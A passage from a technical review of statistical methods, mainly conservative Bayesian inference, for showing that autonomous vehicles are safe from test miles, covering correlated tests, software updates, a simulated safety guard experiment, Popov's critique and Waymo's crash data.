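The method needs fewer miles than RAND's once θ is above about one half for the more ambitious goal, or above 0.69 for the goal in the example. If the doubt about the simulator were 30% instead of 10%, θ would be 0.665 and the vehicle would need 290 million miles, slightly more than the classical method requires without any simulations.

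The simulated evidence also supported other pairs of ε and θ, and these need different distances:

| ε, per mile | θ | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.29 | 388 million |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.69 | 241 million |
| 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.855 | 150 million |
| 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.89 | 124 million |
| 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.90 | 830 million |

The developer may use whichever pair requires the fewest miles, because each pair is a true but partial statement of the same belief and the theorem gives a valid lower limit on confidence for each. Here the best choice is near 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, which cuts the requirement to about 124 million miles.

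A modest amount of testing can support less demanding claims. For a vehicle on a farm or an industrial site, Zhao and colleagues consider a bound of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of one in 10,000. With θ = 0.9, the formula gives about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by the classical method.

### How much the prior contributes

The test needs fewer miles because of the prior. With θ = 0.9, the odds that the vehicle meets its goal are 9 to 1 before the test, and 69 million miles without a death raise them only to 19 to 1. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete this test without a death 47% of the time, compared with 5% for the RAND test. In the invented example, the figure is about 20%.

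At θ = 0.95 the vehicle needs no test miles, because an assessor who is 95% sure that the rate is below ε must be at least 95% sure that it is below the higher bound p. But the whole claim would then rest on simulation, component tests and the analysis of guards, and any error in that evidence would directly affect the conclusion. The example avoids this because the 10% doubt about the simulator keeps θ at or below 0.9. As long as that doubt remains, better simulated results cannot bring the requirement below about 69 million miles.

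The prior also limits what the test can show. If p is below ε, the least favourable prior can put the probability θ between p and ε, leaving none on rates that satisfy the claim. The confidence is then zero, however far the vehicle drives. A developer with the example's prior could never show that the vehicle is ten times safer than a human driver, because that claim requires a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁹. Only the first pair in the second table has a lower ε, and testing with that pair would take about 43 billion miles.

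Supporting a claim only slightly weaker than the engineering goal takes many test miles, because the formula divides by p − ε. With the example's prior, a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁹ would take 1.3 billion miles, compared with about 750 million by the classical method. A bound of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ would take almost 12 billion. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a hidden assumption in the prior should not lead an assessor to believe in a rate better than ε without a reason. An assessor with such a reason can add it as a further constraint.

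### After a death

A death in the test changes where the least favourable prior puts its probability. The likelihood xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is highest when x equals the observed rate, k/n, and falls on both sides. A vehicle that is far safer than the observed rate is therefore an unlikely source of the record. In the cases below, the least favourable prior moves θ from ε down to the floor, and the distance becomes

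n ≈ [k ln(p/f) + ln((1 − θ)/θ) + ln(c/(1 − c))] / (p − f).

With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the new term adds about 16.2 to the numerator for each death, compared with a total of 0.75 for the strong prior with no deaths. If the first death occurred just as a developer completed the 69 million miles, the developer would need about 1.5 billion more miles without another death to regain 95% confidence in the same bound. This assumes that the developer finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and leaves the vehicle unchanged.

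Zhao and colleagues give results for one death and for 43, with different bounds. They use a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, and in the last row of the table they repeat the calculation with a floor equal to their engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Prior | 1 death, bound 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 deaths, bound 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.15 billion miles | 6.40 billion |
| Least favourable, θ = 0.9, floor 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |
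| Least favourable, θ = 0.9, floor 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.09 billion | 22.0 billion |

Zhao and colleagues also list classical distances, but these make a poor comparison. Their entry for one death, 243 million miles, appears to be 1/p. At that distance, the observed rate would equal the bound, which is far from showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below it. Their entry for 43 deaths, 4.97 billion miles, is likewise close to 43/p. A classical 95% bound after one death would require about the same distance as the uniform prior does.

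The least favourable prior requires three times as many miles as the uniform prior after one death and 12 times as many after 43. Zhao and colleagues defend the larger requirement on grounds of public safety, which is reasonable for one death but hard to accept for 43. A vehicle with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles would have an observed rate 16 times lower than the bound, and ordinary statistics would already give an excellent estimate of its rate. The method requires so many miles because it still allows for the possibility that a good vehicle has a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, at which 43 deaths are practically impossible.

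The floor therefore deserves attention even though it has no effect in a test without deaths. In the invented example, with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, one death would raise the requirement from 150 million miles to 1.6 billion. If accident statistics showed that burst tyres and similar failures keep the rate above 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the requirement would be about 540 million, not far above RAND's 435 million for one death. A developer can collect that evidence before the test begins, and it would save about a billion miles of driving if a death occurred.

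### A prior that is worst for one purpose only

Zhao and colleagues warn against finding the least favourable prior once and then using it for every question about the vehicle. A prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound does not also give the highest expected death rate, so using it to estimate that rate produces an answer that is too optimistic.

Suppose the vehicle has driven a million miles without a death, with θ = 0.9 and ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both priors in the next table satisfy the assessor's constraints and place probability θ at ε. They differ only in the death rate they assume if the vehicle has missed its goal.

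| Rate if the vehicle has missed its goal | Confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver | Expected deaths per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the human rate | 90.1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| About 1 per million miles | 96.2% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

A million test miles without a death can hardly distinguish a good vehicle from one only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, so the slightly worse vehicle is the possibility that most limits confidence. A much worse vehicle would probably have caused a death already, so the clean record is strong evidence against that possibility. The expected fatality rate also depends on how dangerous the vehicle might be. A vehicle that kills once per million miles on average has a fair chance of passing the test, and its fatality rate is high enough to account for most of the expected rate.

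An assessor who used the first prior for both purposes would report an expected rate about a ninth of the human one, when the evidence allows for a rate 3.6 times the human one. An assessor who used the second for both would report 96% confidence and approve the vehicle, when the constraints justify only 90% confidence. A regulator concerned with expected deaths therefore needs a different calculation from an insurer concerned with the chance of any claim in the next year, even if they agree on θ and ε.

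### When miles are not independent

All these results treat each mile as an independent trial. But failures on the road can come in runs, for example when a sudden change in conditions causes a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, replace the assumption of independence with a probability that it is wrong.

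They use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has the failure rate x and a second unknown, r, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If r equals x, miles are independent. If r is higher, failures cluster, and the chance of a failure after a success falls to

(1 − r)x / (1 − x).

With r = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so runs begin about a tenth as often as single failures would. A vehicle that fails at the human fatality rate would start a run roughly every 900 million miles, so a test of 275 million miles would usually include no failures. With r = 1, the vehicle fails on every mile or on none, so it passes a test of any length with probability 1 − x, which is almost 1.

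Suppose the assessor gives a probability φ to positive correlation. The least favourable prior puts all of φ on this extreme case, with a rate just above the bound. After n miles without a failure, the confidence is approximately

c ≈ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−pn) + φ].

The term for an independent bad vehicle shrinks quickly as miles accumulate, while φ stays the same. The term for a good vehicle eventually shrinks too, because even a vehicle that meets the goal should fail sooner or later. Beyond a certain distance, more miles without a failure therefore lower confidence that the vehicle meets the goal.

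In the invented example, φ = 0.01 raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 150 million miles to about 213 million. Confidence peaks just below 96% and drops under 95% again after about 456 million miles. With φ = 0.02, it never reaches 95%. Doubt has less effect with the published prior, where θ = 0.9 and ε is a hundredth of the human rate. There, φ = 0.01 raises the distance from 69 million miles to 82 million, and confidence stays above 95% until about 14 billion miles. But for any prior, 95% confidence is unattainable if φ is above θ/19, which is 0.047 when θ is 0.9.

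Salako and Zhao report an even stronger effect for a system that has passed 100,000 tests, with an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

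When a system may be free of faults, ε can be set to zero. The term for a good system then does not shrink, so confidence never falls as successes accumulate. It levels off at about θ/(θ + φ), because the tests cannot distinguish a perfect system from a faulty one whose faults have not appeared. A guard simple enough to be possibly perfect has this further advantage, but it can support the whole vehicle's safety only to the extent that it covers the hazards.

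A few failures can help in the long run. A vehicle with r = 1 that failed once would fail on every later mile, so a single failure followed by many successes rules out r = 1. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, which uses a bound of 10⁻⁸ and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, confidence after a failure can eventually approach certainty, but this takes far more miles, and even more if failures occurred in succession. If the assessor started with at least as much belief in positive correlation as in the engineering goal (φ ≥ θ), and the failures were isolated, confidence stays at zero however long the test continues.

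Salako and Zhao point to ordinary ways a long clean record can mislead, even though the model's extreme case, in which a car kills someone on every mile or on none, looks like an artefact. The test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or the procedure for detecting failures may overlook some. A fleet that had only driven in fine weather would produce a record like this. Testers can look for evidence against these explanations, for instance by checking the log against an independent source and comparing the test routes with the operational profile, but more miles of the same kind would not help. The model is also limited because it accounts only for dependence on the previous mile and keeps r constant throughout the vehicle's operation.

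### Logs that omit the type of failure

A test log might also record that a checker failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad ask whether an assessor with only that log can still reach a conservative conclusion. They use the same θ, ε and floor as Zhao and colleagues, but per decision instead of per mile, and make a claim about the total probability of either failure.

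Whether the assessor can tell misses from false alarms makes no difference while the checker has no failures. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type needs at least as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who does not, and sometimes far more, even though extra information usually helps. Suppose the failure was a miss. A checker that meets its overall goal might have nearly all its failures as false alarms and almost never miss a danger. A miss would be extremely unlikely from such a checker, so observing one is strong evidence against the vehicle having a good checker. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred cannot take this possibility into account.

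Knowing the failure's type makes the most difference after a very long record. If the failure comes after about 900 billion successful decisions, the assessor who knows its type needs about 10¹³ more successes, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor who does not. For a checker making ten decisions a second at 25 miles per hour, that is 7 billion miles of driving instead of about 7 million. But a record that long supports a claim only slightly weaker than the engineering goal. For a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per decision, a hundred times weaker than the goal, knowing the type adds only about 6% to the successes needed.

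The floor on error rates matters more. The figures above assume that false alarms and misses each have a probability of at least one in 10¹⁵ per decision. If the assessor can justify a floor only for the two combined, a good checker might be incapable of one type of error. A single error of that type would then rule out the possibility that the checker is good, and no number of later successes would restore any confidence that it is. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that a good checker can make each type of error, for example from the error rates of the best comparable systems.

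When logs don't record the type of each failure and can't be corrected, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible split between false alarms and misses, then use the lowest. With two failures of unknown type, there are three cases: two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Popov's criticism is that a conservative analysis can be too optimistic when it ignores driving conditions. Salako and Muhammad explain that the analysis is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation.

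This work treats a false alarm and a miss as equally serious, and it does not translate failures per decision into crashes per mile. Its practical value is a warning to log the sensor data around each failure, because a developer can later determine the failure's type from that data but not from a count of failures alone.

### Earning confidence in stages

Someone must drive the 150 million miles in the example before anyone can make the claim. If the vehicle is no safer than a human driver, those miles will cause 1.6 deaths on average. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) therefore ask only how much further the fleet can drive, given its record so far, with, say, 95% confidence that it will not have a mishap. They call this distance the confidence horizon. It grows as the fleet operates without a mishap, which can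 justify a larger fleet.

In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the vehicle's self-driving functions contain no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The least favourable prior puts the rest on a single failure rate, at which a faulty vehicle is quite likely to have survived the past but unlikely to survive the future. Suppose the prior probability is 0.92 and the fleet is to operate for five times as long as it has so far. The worst faulty vehicle then has a 69% chance of having reached this point without a mishap and a 16% chance of completing the next stage. The confidence in a stage without mishaps is

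(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69 × 0.16) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) = 0.95.

Only the ratio of future to past operation matters, so a prior that supports five more days of operation after one day also supports five more years after one year. A growing fleet reaches this limit sooner. If a fleet adds vehicles at a constant rate, its total operation increases with the square of time, so it completes k times its past operation in √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as it has been operating. For k = 5, this factor is 1.45.

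| Future operation, as a multiple of the past | Future time, if the fleet grows steadily | Prior needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.95 |

A short stage requires far less prior confidence than a long one. If the stage is a hundred times longer than the test record, the assessor needs almost as much confidence before seeing the record as they want to have afterwards. This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 result.

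Bishop and colleagues give the example of a fleet of simple vehicles on a controlled site such as a mine, with a prior of 0.92. Five vehicles operate for two years, and those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, enough for the same fleet to run for ten years. If production then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months, though this period lengthens again as the larger fleet builds up its own record. If production instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year, the period never drops below 15.4 months. An operator can use such calculations to decide how fast to expand.

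Road vehicles are harder, because no assessor would give much probability to their having no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest treating a very low failure rate as if it were zero during early testing. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is below one in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in each stage, so each stage can be three times as long as all the operation before it. Each test vehicle drives 10,000 kilometres a month. Running one vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third gives 13 vehicle-months of operation, after which the nine can continue for another 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, over which the chance of an accident at the stated rate is only 1%.

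In the invented example, θ = 0.855, so each stage could be about one and a half times as long as all the driving so far. A million miles without a death would support about 1.5 million more. This approximation fails for long stages, because even a vehicle with a rate of exactly 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile has a 5% chance of a death in 16.5 million miles. No stage longer than that can have 95% confidence of passing without a death, however good the record. To go further, the developer would have to lower ε with new evidence from simulation and verification while the fleet is driving. Bishop and colleagues expect manufacturers to do this, but do not say how much it could achieve.

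The most serious objection comes from *SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a talk on testing safety-critical systems. It argues that relying on mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the people who share the road with the first vehicles to undue risk, even when the argument starts from a system that is "probably perfect". It proposes building up confidence in the safety case instead. The objection is strong in the road example because the assessor begins with a 20% doubt and has no earlier record to reduce it in the first month. The method makes that risk explicit and limits how fast it can grow, but the decision to accept it has to rest on the evidence collected before the first vehicle leaves the test track.

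A single mishap also reduces confidence to zero, since it proves that the vehicle has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 strongly suggests that something is wrong. The rule becomes too strict later, because a vehicle that exactly meets its target has a 10% chance of an accident within the first tenth of the target distance and an even chance within 70% of it. They see the method as suitable for the whole life of a simple vehicle on a controlled site, but only for the early deployment of a car on public roads.

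It also requires the vehicle and its conditions of use to stay the same from one stage to the next. After a change, an old record may count for much less. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions raise confidence for the new conditions from 84.4% to only about 89.9%, where it levels off.

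## When the software, the city or the traffic changes

A clean record supports a claim about future driving only if the failure rate stays the same. A software update can change the rate by altering how the vehicle responds, and a move to another city can change it by altering the mix of situations the vehicle encounters, as in the earlier example of motorways and city streets.

Developers can't repeat a test of tens or hundreds of millions of miles after every update. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, assessors currently either count the old evidence in full or discard it. Several industries accept a change if the new system is no worse than the old one. Transport engineers call this "globally at least equivalent", and American medical regulation has a similar concept, "substantial equivalence". But these rules don't specify how much weight to give a judgement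 of equivalence once new test results arrive.

### From version A to version B

Zhao and colleagues extend their single-version theorem to two unknown failure rates, one for version A and one for version B. The assessor states the prior confidence θ that A meets the engineering goal ε and the probability φ that B is no worse than A. The same mathematics applies if A and B are two cities and the vehicle is unchanged.

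The least favourable prior now has three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the engineering goal | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both versions just miss the claimed bound | 1 − θ |
| A is as good as technology allows, but B just misses the bound | 1 − φ |

After a miles with version A and b miles with version B, all without a death, the confidence that B satisfies the bound p is approximately

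c ≈ (θ + φ − 1)e^(−ε(a+b)) / [(θ + φ − 1)e^(−ε(a+b)) + (1 − θ)e^(−p(a+b)) + (1 − φ)e^(−pb)].

The last term does not contain *a*, because a nearly perfect version A would almost certainly have produced a clean record. Version A's miles therefore do not reduce the possibility that B is worse than A.

Zhao and colleagues use the same figures as before: θ = 0.9, a goal of one hundredth of the human fatality rate, and the human rate as the bound. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence in A. The next table also shows what version B would need if A had not driven at all.

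| Confidence that B is no worse (φ) | Confidence in B after A's miles | Miles B needs without A's record | Miles B needs with A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | 194 million | 177 million |

The reported figure for the last case is about 170 million miles. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, every mile A has driven counts towards B. A 1% doubt reduces that credit by 19 million miles, and a 20% doubt makes the old record almost worthless.

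In the last row, version B needs well over twice the 69 million miles that version A needed, even though B is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the 69 million miles depended on a 90% belief that A met its goal, and the assessor has no such belief about B. The two stated probabilities imply only that B meets the goal with a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 70%. From that starting point, B would need 194 million miles if the assessor ignored A's record, and using the record reduces this by 17 million. An assessor whose reasons for the 90% apply equally to B, perhaps because the same team verified both versions in the same way, should state that belief about B as well.

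A much longer record for A does not always remove the need for B to drive its own miles. With φ = 0.99, B needs none once A has driven about 93 million. With φ = 0.8, B always needs at least about 160 million miles, and the requirement starts to rise again after A has driven about 360 million. By then A's record is strong evidence that A is nearly perfect, and under the least favourable prior, A can be nearly perfect only if B misses the bound.

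### Improvements that hold however good the old version was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) attributes these effects to an ambiguity in the belief that B is probably no worse than A.

Suppose a company replaces system A with system B, which was built by a stricter method, and past records show that systems built that way are usually at least as safe. If A turns out to be exceptionally good, B is less likely to match it. But if B consists of A plus an independent guard, it fails only on demands where A would also have failed. B is then no worse than A, however good A is, unless the engineers have made a mistake in their analysis. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. In their example, confidence in B rises steadily as A's clean record grows, instead of falling after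 a certain point.

The benefit has a limit. As A's record grows, the confidence in B approaches

φ(1 − ε)ᵇ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ],

which is the single-version result with φ in place of θ. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that each version meets the engineering goal, and 93% confident that the change is an unconditional improvement. With a very long record for A, version B would need about 33 million miles instead of 69 million. If φ were 95% or more, it would need none. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues have proved only this limiting case, so they do not give the benefit of a record of ordinary length.

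They consider it rare for an extra safety channel to reduce safety. That is plausible for a reactor's shutdown system, but the developer of a driving guard would first have to show that its needless braking rarely causes collisions. Many updates are also not meant to improve safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention changes made to improve performance, which give no reason to assume that B is at least as safe.

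A change of season is a simpler case because the vehicle stays the same. In an invented example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving in one city, and the assessor is therefore 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 clean summer ones. This equivalence is rough, since the published confidence after 200 summer scenarios alone is 84.4%, while the single-version formula gives 82.7%. Inferring 90% confidence from the 14% and 9% figures is also a judgement. Summer may bring fewer wet roads but more cyclists, and a count of adverse scenarios would miss the extra cyclists if the analysts had defined "adverse" by the weather.

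### A safer driver with a less effective guard

Developers often retrain driving networks. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether a new version that crashes less in tests is also no worse when the car has a guard. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good driving. They saved five successive versions during training, C1 to C5.

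The guard stayed the same throughout. It contained no machine learning and used lidar, a different sensor from the controller's. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and it triggered emergency braking when the remaining distance was too short.

Each controller attempted 2,400 trips, from 150 starting points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. The lowest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

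Coverage was the share of the controller's crashes that the guard prevented. To measure it, Terrosi and colleagues recorded every action of the controller and replayed the trip exactly. The guard could raise alarms throughout the replay but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They chose two seconds to suit the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Simply repeating the trip with the guard switched on would not have measured coverage, because an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard.

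| Controller | Normal traffic: crashes per km without guard | Coverage | Crashes per km with guard | Twice the vehicles: crashes per km without guard | Coverage | Crashes per km with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
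| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The guard made every controller safer. C5 was the best controller without the guard, but it crashed more often than C2 when both had it. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the guard and 18% more often with it. The same reversal appeared at all four traffic levels, though in normal traffic the difference was only 4%.

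The cause is that C5 had, in effect, learned to handle situations that the guard already handled well. With twice the vehicles, C2 would have crashed 69 times per 100 kilometres without the guard, which prevented about 52 of these crashes. C5 would have crashed 51 times, and the guard prevented about 31. Training had removed 18 crashes, but the guard prevented 21 fewer, so the crashes that still happened rose from about 17 to about 20.

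A developer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it still applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Each coverage figure rests on at most 600 trips. The drop from 76% to 57% is far too large to be chance, but the increase in the vehicle's own crash rate is at the edge of what chance could produce. Terrosi and colleagues offer their figures only to show that the effect exists, and do not estimate how common it is. They followed only one course of training, and their simulated car was extremely unsafe, crashing once every one to three and a half kilometres depending on the controller.

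The set-up also left out any harm from false alarms. The guard raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulator's steps. At ten steps a second, even 0.5% is one every 20 seconds. A real car could not use such a guard, and one that raised fewer false alarms might have different coverage.

A lower crash rate for the controller alone does not justify a high φ for the vehicle, so the developer has to test the controller and guard together after every retraining. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the guard's alarms as a training signal would make the problem worse. It might, because the controller would learn to avoid exactly the situations that the guard detects.

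### A separate failure rate for each condition

The two-variable theorem handles one change at a time, but a vehicle's driving conditions change constantly. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, applies the model mentioned earlier, with one prior for each operating condition and another for the mix of conditions. Each mile updates beliefs about both how dangerous the current condition is and how often the vehicle drives in it.

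Popov works through an invented example with five vehicles and five conditions. The accident probabilities are far higher than any real vehicle's, so only the pattern matters. Before the test, the assessor expects the vehicles to spend 10% of their miles in the riskiest condition, and the mean accident probability is 0.0023 per mile. The vehicle AV3 then drives 100 miles without an accident, but 45 of them are in the riskiest condition:

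| Condition | Expected share of miles before | AV3's miles | Expected share after | Mean accident probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45 | 27.5% | 0.0066 | 0.0058 |
| 2 | 10% | 30 | 20% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 40% | 7 | 23.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 30% | 9 | 19.5% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 10% | 9 | 9.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

The estimate for every condition improves or stays about the same, but the overall mean rises to 0.0030. The new mix of conditions alone would have raised it to 0.0033, and the 100 miles without a failure lower it only slightly. In a model with a single failure rate, those miles would improve the estimate whatever the conditions were.

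The size of the rise depends on how firmly the assessor believed in the original mix. Popov gives that belief the weight of 100 miles, so it counts as much as AV3's 100 miles. If it had the weight of 10,000 miles, the mean would fall to 0.0022 instead. The model also treats each mile as an independent draw from the mix, but conditions persist from one mile to the next. Forty-five miles in heavy city traffic may all come from one afternoon, which is much weaker evidence about next month than 45 separate trips. As an alternative, Popov suggests modelling how the vehicle moves from one condition to another.

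One vehicle learns slowly about rare accidents, so Popov combines two sources of data. Every vehicle reports its miles and accidents in each condition to the manufacturer, which pools them and sends back updated accident probabilities for each condition. The vehicle then weights these by its own mix, because the fleet's average mix may not describe how any particular owner drives. In the example, the five vehicles drive 500 miles without an accident:

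| Vehicle | Mean before | After, own data only | After, fleet data with own mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1, mostly in safer conditions | 0.0023 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| AV3, often in the riskiest condition | 0.0023 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |

The other vehicles' accident-free miles lower AV3's estimated accident probability, but it is still higher than AV1's. A manufacturer could use the difference to warn the owners of vehicles like AV3 without recalling the whole fleet. If AV3 had instead been in two accidents, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2, its mean accident probability would be 0.0040 from its own data alone and 0.0034 with the fleet's data.

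The manufacturer can make the same calculation before entering a new city. If it expected to drive 40% of its miles there in condition 1 and 15% in each of the others, the fleet's data would give a mean of 0.0030, compared with 0.0025 for the fleet's current mix. This works only for conditions the fleet has already driven in. Popov observes that data from a moderate climate may include nothing comparable to a polar winter.

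The method also requires every mile driven in a given condition to be about equally dangerous. "City street at night" could meet this requirement in one city and fail it in another with different road markings or traffic lights. The vehicles must also correctly recognise which condition they are in. Popov looked for real data to test the method, but the accident databases he examined from the United States, Britain and Germany were not detailed enough.

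### Popov's dispute with conservative inference

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) uses the same five vehicles to argue that conservative Bayesian inference can give optimistic results when there are no accidents and extremely pessimistic results when there are a few.

In the test without accidents, the fleet drove 127 of its 500 miles in the riskiest condition, about 25% instead of the expected 10%. Popov compares the confidence that each method gives in two bounds on the accident probability:

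| Method | Confidence in 0.002 or less | Confidence in 0.003 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before the 500 miles | 41% | 82% |
| Popov's model with five conditions | 36% | 76% |
| Conservative inference, as Popov calculates it | 54% | 93% |
| Conservative inference, corrected | 41% | 82% |

The third row overstates the difference. The prior gives a 41% probability to rates of 0.002 or less, but Popov's calculation places all of that 41% at 0.001, although the prior gives only about 3% to rates of 0.001 or less. He makes the same substitution for the other bound. The last row keeps each probability at the bound for which the assessor stated it. A rate exactly at the bound and one just above it are then almost equally likely to produce a clean record, so the 500 miles add nothing. The corrected figures are still higher than those of Popov's model, so his charge of optimism still holds, but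 it is weaker.

Conservative inference can be defended on the grounds that its guarantee is limited. As Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe it, the guarantee covers only the priors that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. It also holds only within the chosen statistical model, which here has one unchanging failure rate. Popov's model lets the rate change with the mix of conditions, so its lower answer does not contradict the theorem. Accordingly, Popov objected in a 2026 talk that the method optimises for conservatism after starting from the "wrong" model.

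That complaint seems fair for a young fleet whose routes are still changing. An assessor can use a single rate for a large fleet with a settled mix of conditions, and Popov himself accepts that ignoring the mix may be justified there. Anyone who uses a single rate elsewhere needs separate evidence that the test miles resemble the future ones, because the calculation would not show a mismatch.

The charge of pessimism concerns the test in which AV3 had two accidents. After that test, Popov's model gives 34% confidence in a bound of 0.002, while conservative inference gives 0.003%. The talk calls conservative inference too "brittle" for practical use. A vehicle that exactly met the bound would have at least two accidents in 500 miles about 26% of the time, so AV3's two accidents are far too weak as evidence against the bound to justify confidence as low as 0.003%.

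Most of the drop in confidence comes from the floor on the failure rate, which matters only after an accident. Popov sets it at one accident in 100,000 miles. With a floor of one in 2,000 miles, the confidence would be about 6%, still far below 34%, but conservative inference also uses much less information. Popov's complete prior gives almost no probability to rates near one in 100,000, and an assessor who can defend that belief can add it as a constraint.

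Popov's model also makes strong assumptions. It requires complete priors and treats the accident probabilities in different conditions as independent, so a clean record in rain has no effect on what the assessor believes about snow. Popov acknowledges that one fault could cause accidents in several conditions, which would link their probabilities. The single-rate model assumes the opposite, in effect counting a clean mile on a motorway as a clean mile in every other condition too. In Popov's numerical illustration, linking the probabilities makes high overall accident rates more likely, so assuming independence can be optimistic as well.

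A developer could avoid both extremes by making a separate conservative claim for each condition and weighting the bounds by the expected mix of conditions. But each condition would then need enough miles of its own. If heavy rain made up 5% of a fleet's driving, the fleet would have to drive 5.5 billion miles in all to accumulate the classical 275 million fatality-free miles in heavy rain.

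## How operators and regulators use the argument

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. It drove them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. More than a third of that total comes from the first half of 2026, since an earlier version of Waymo's data page listed 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025, covers only the 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025.

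*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that other American operators publish little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. This comparison can show that intersection crashes make up a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes rarely.

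### Waymo's crash record

Waymo counts every crash in which something touched its vehicle in traffic, regardless of fault. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

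The reduction varies by type of crash. Collisions between vehicles at intersections account for 15 of Waymo's injury crashes, against 404 expected at the human rate. Rear-end crashes account for 88, against 169 expected, so they now make up almost half of the total.

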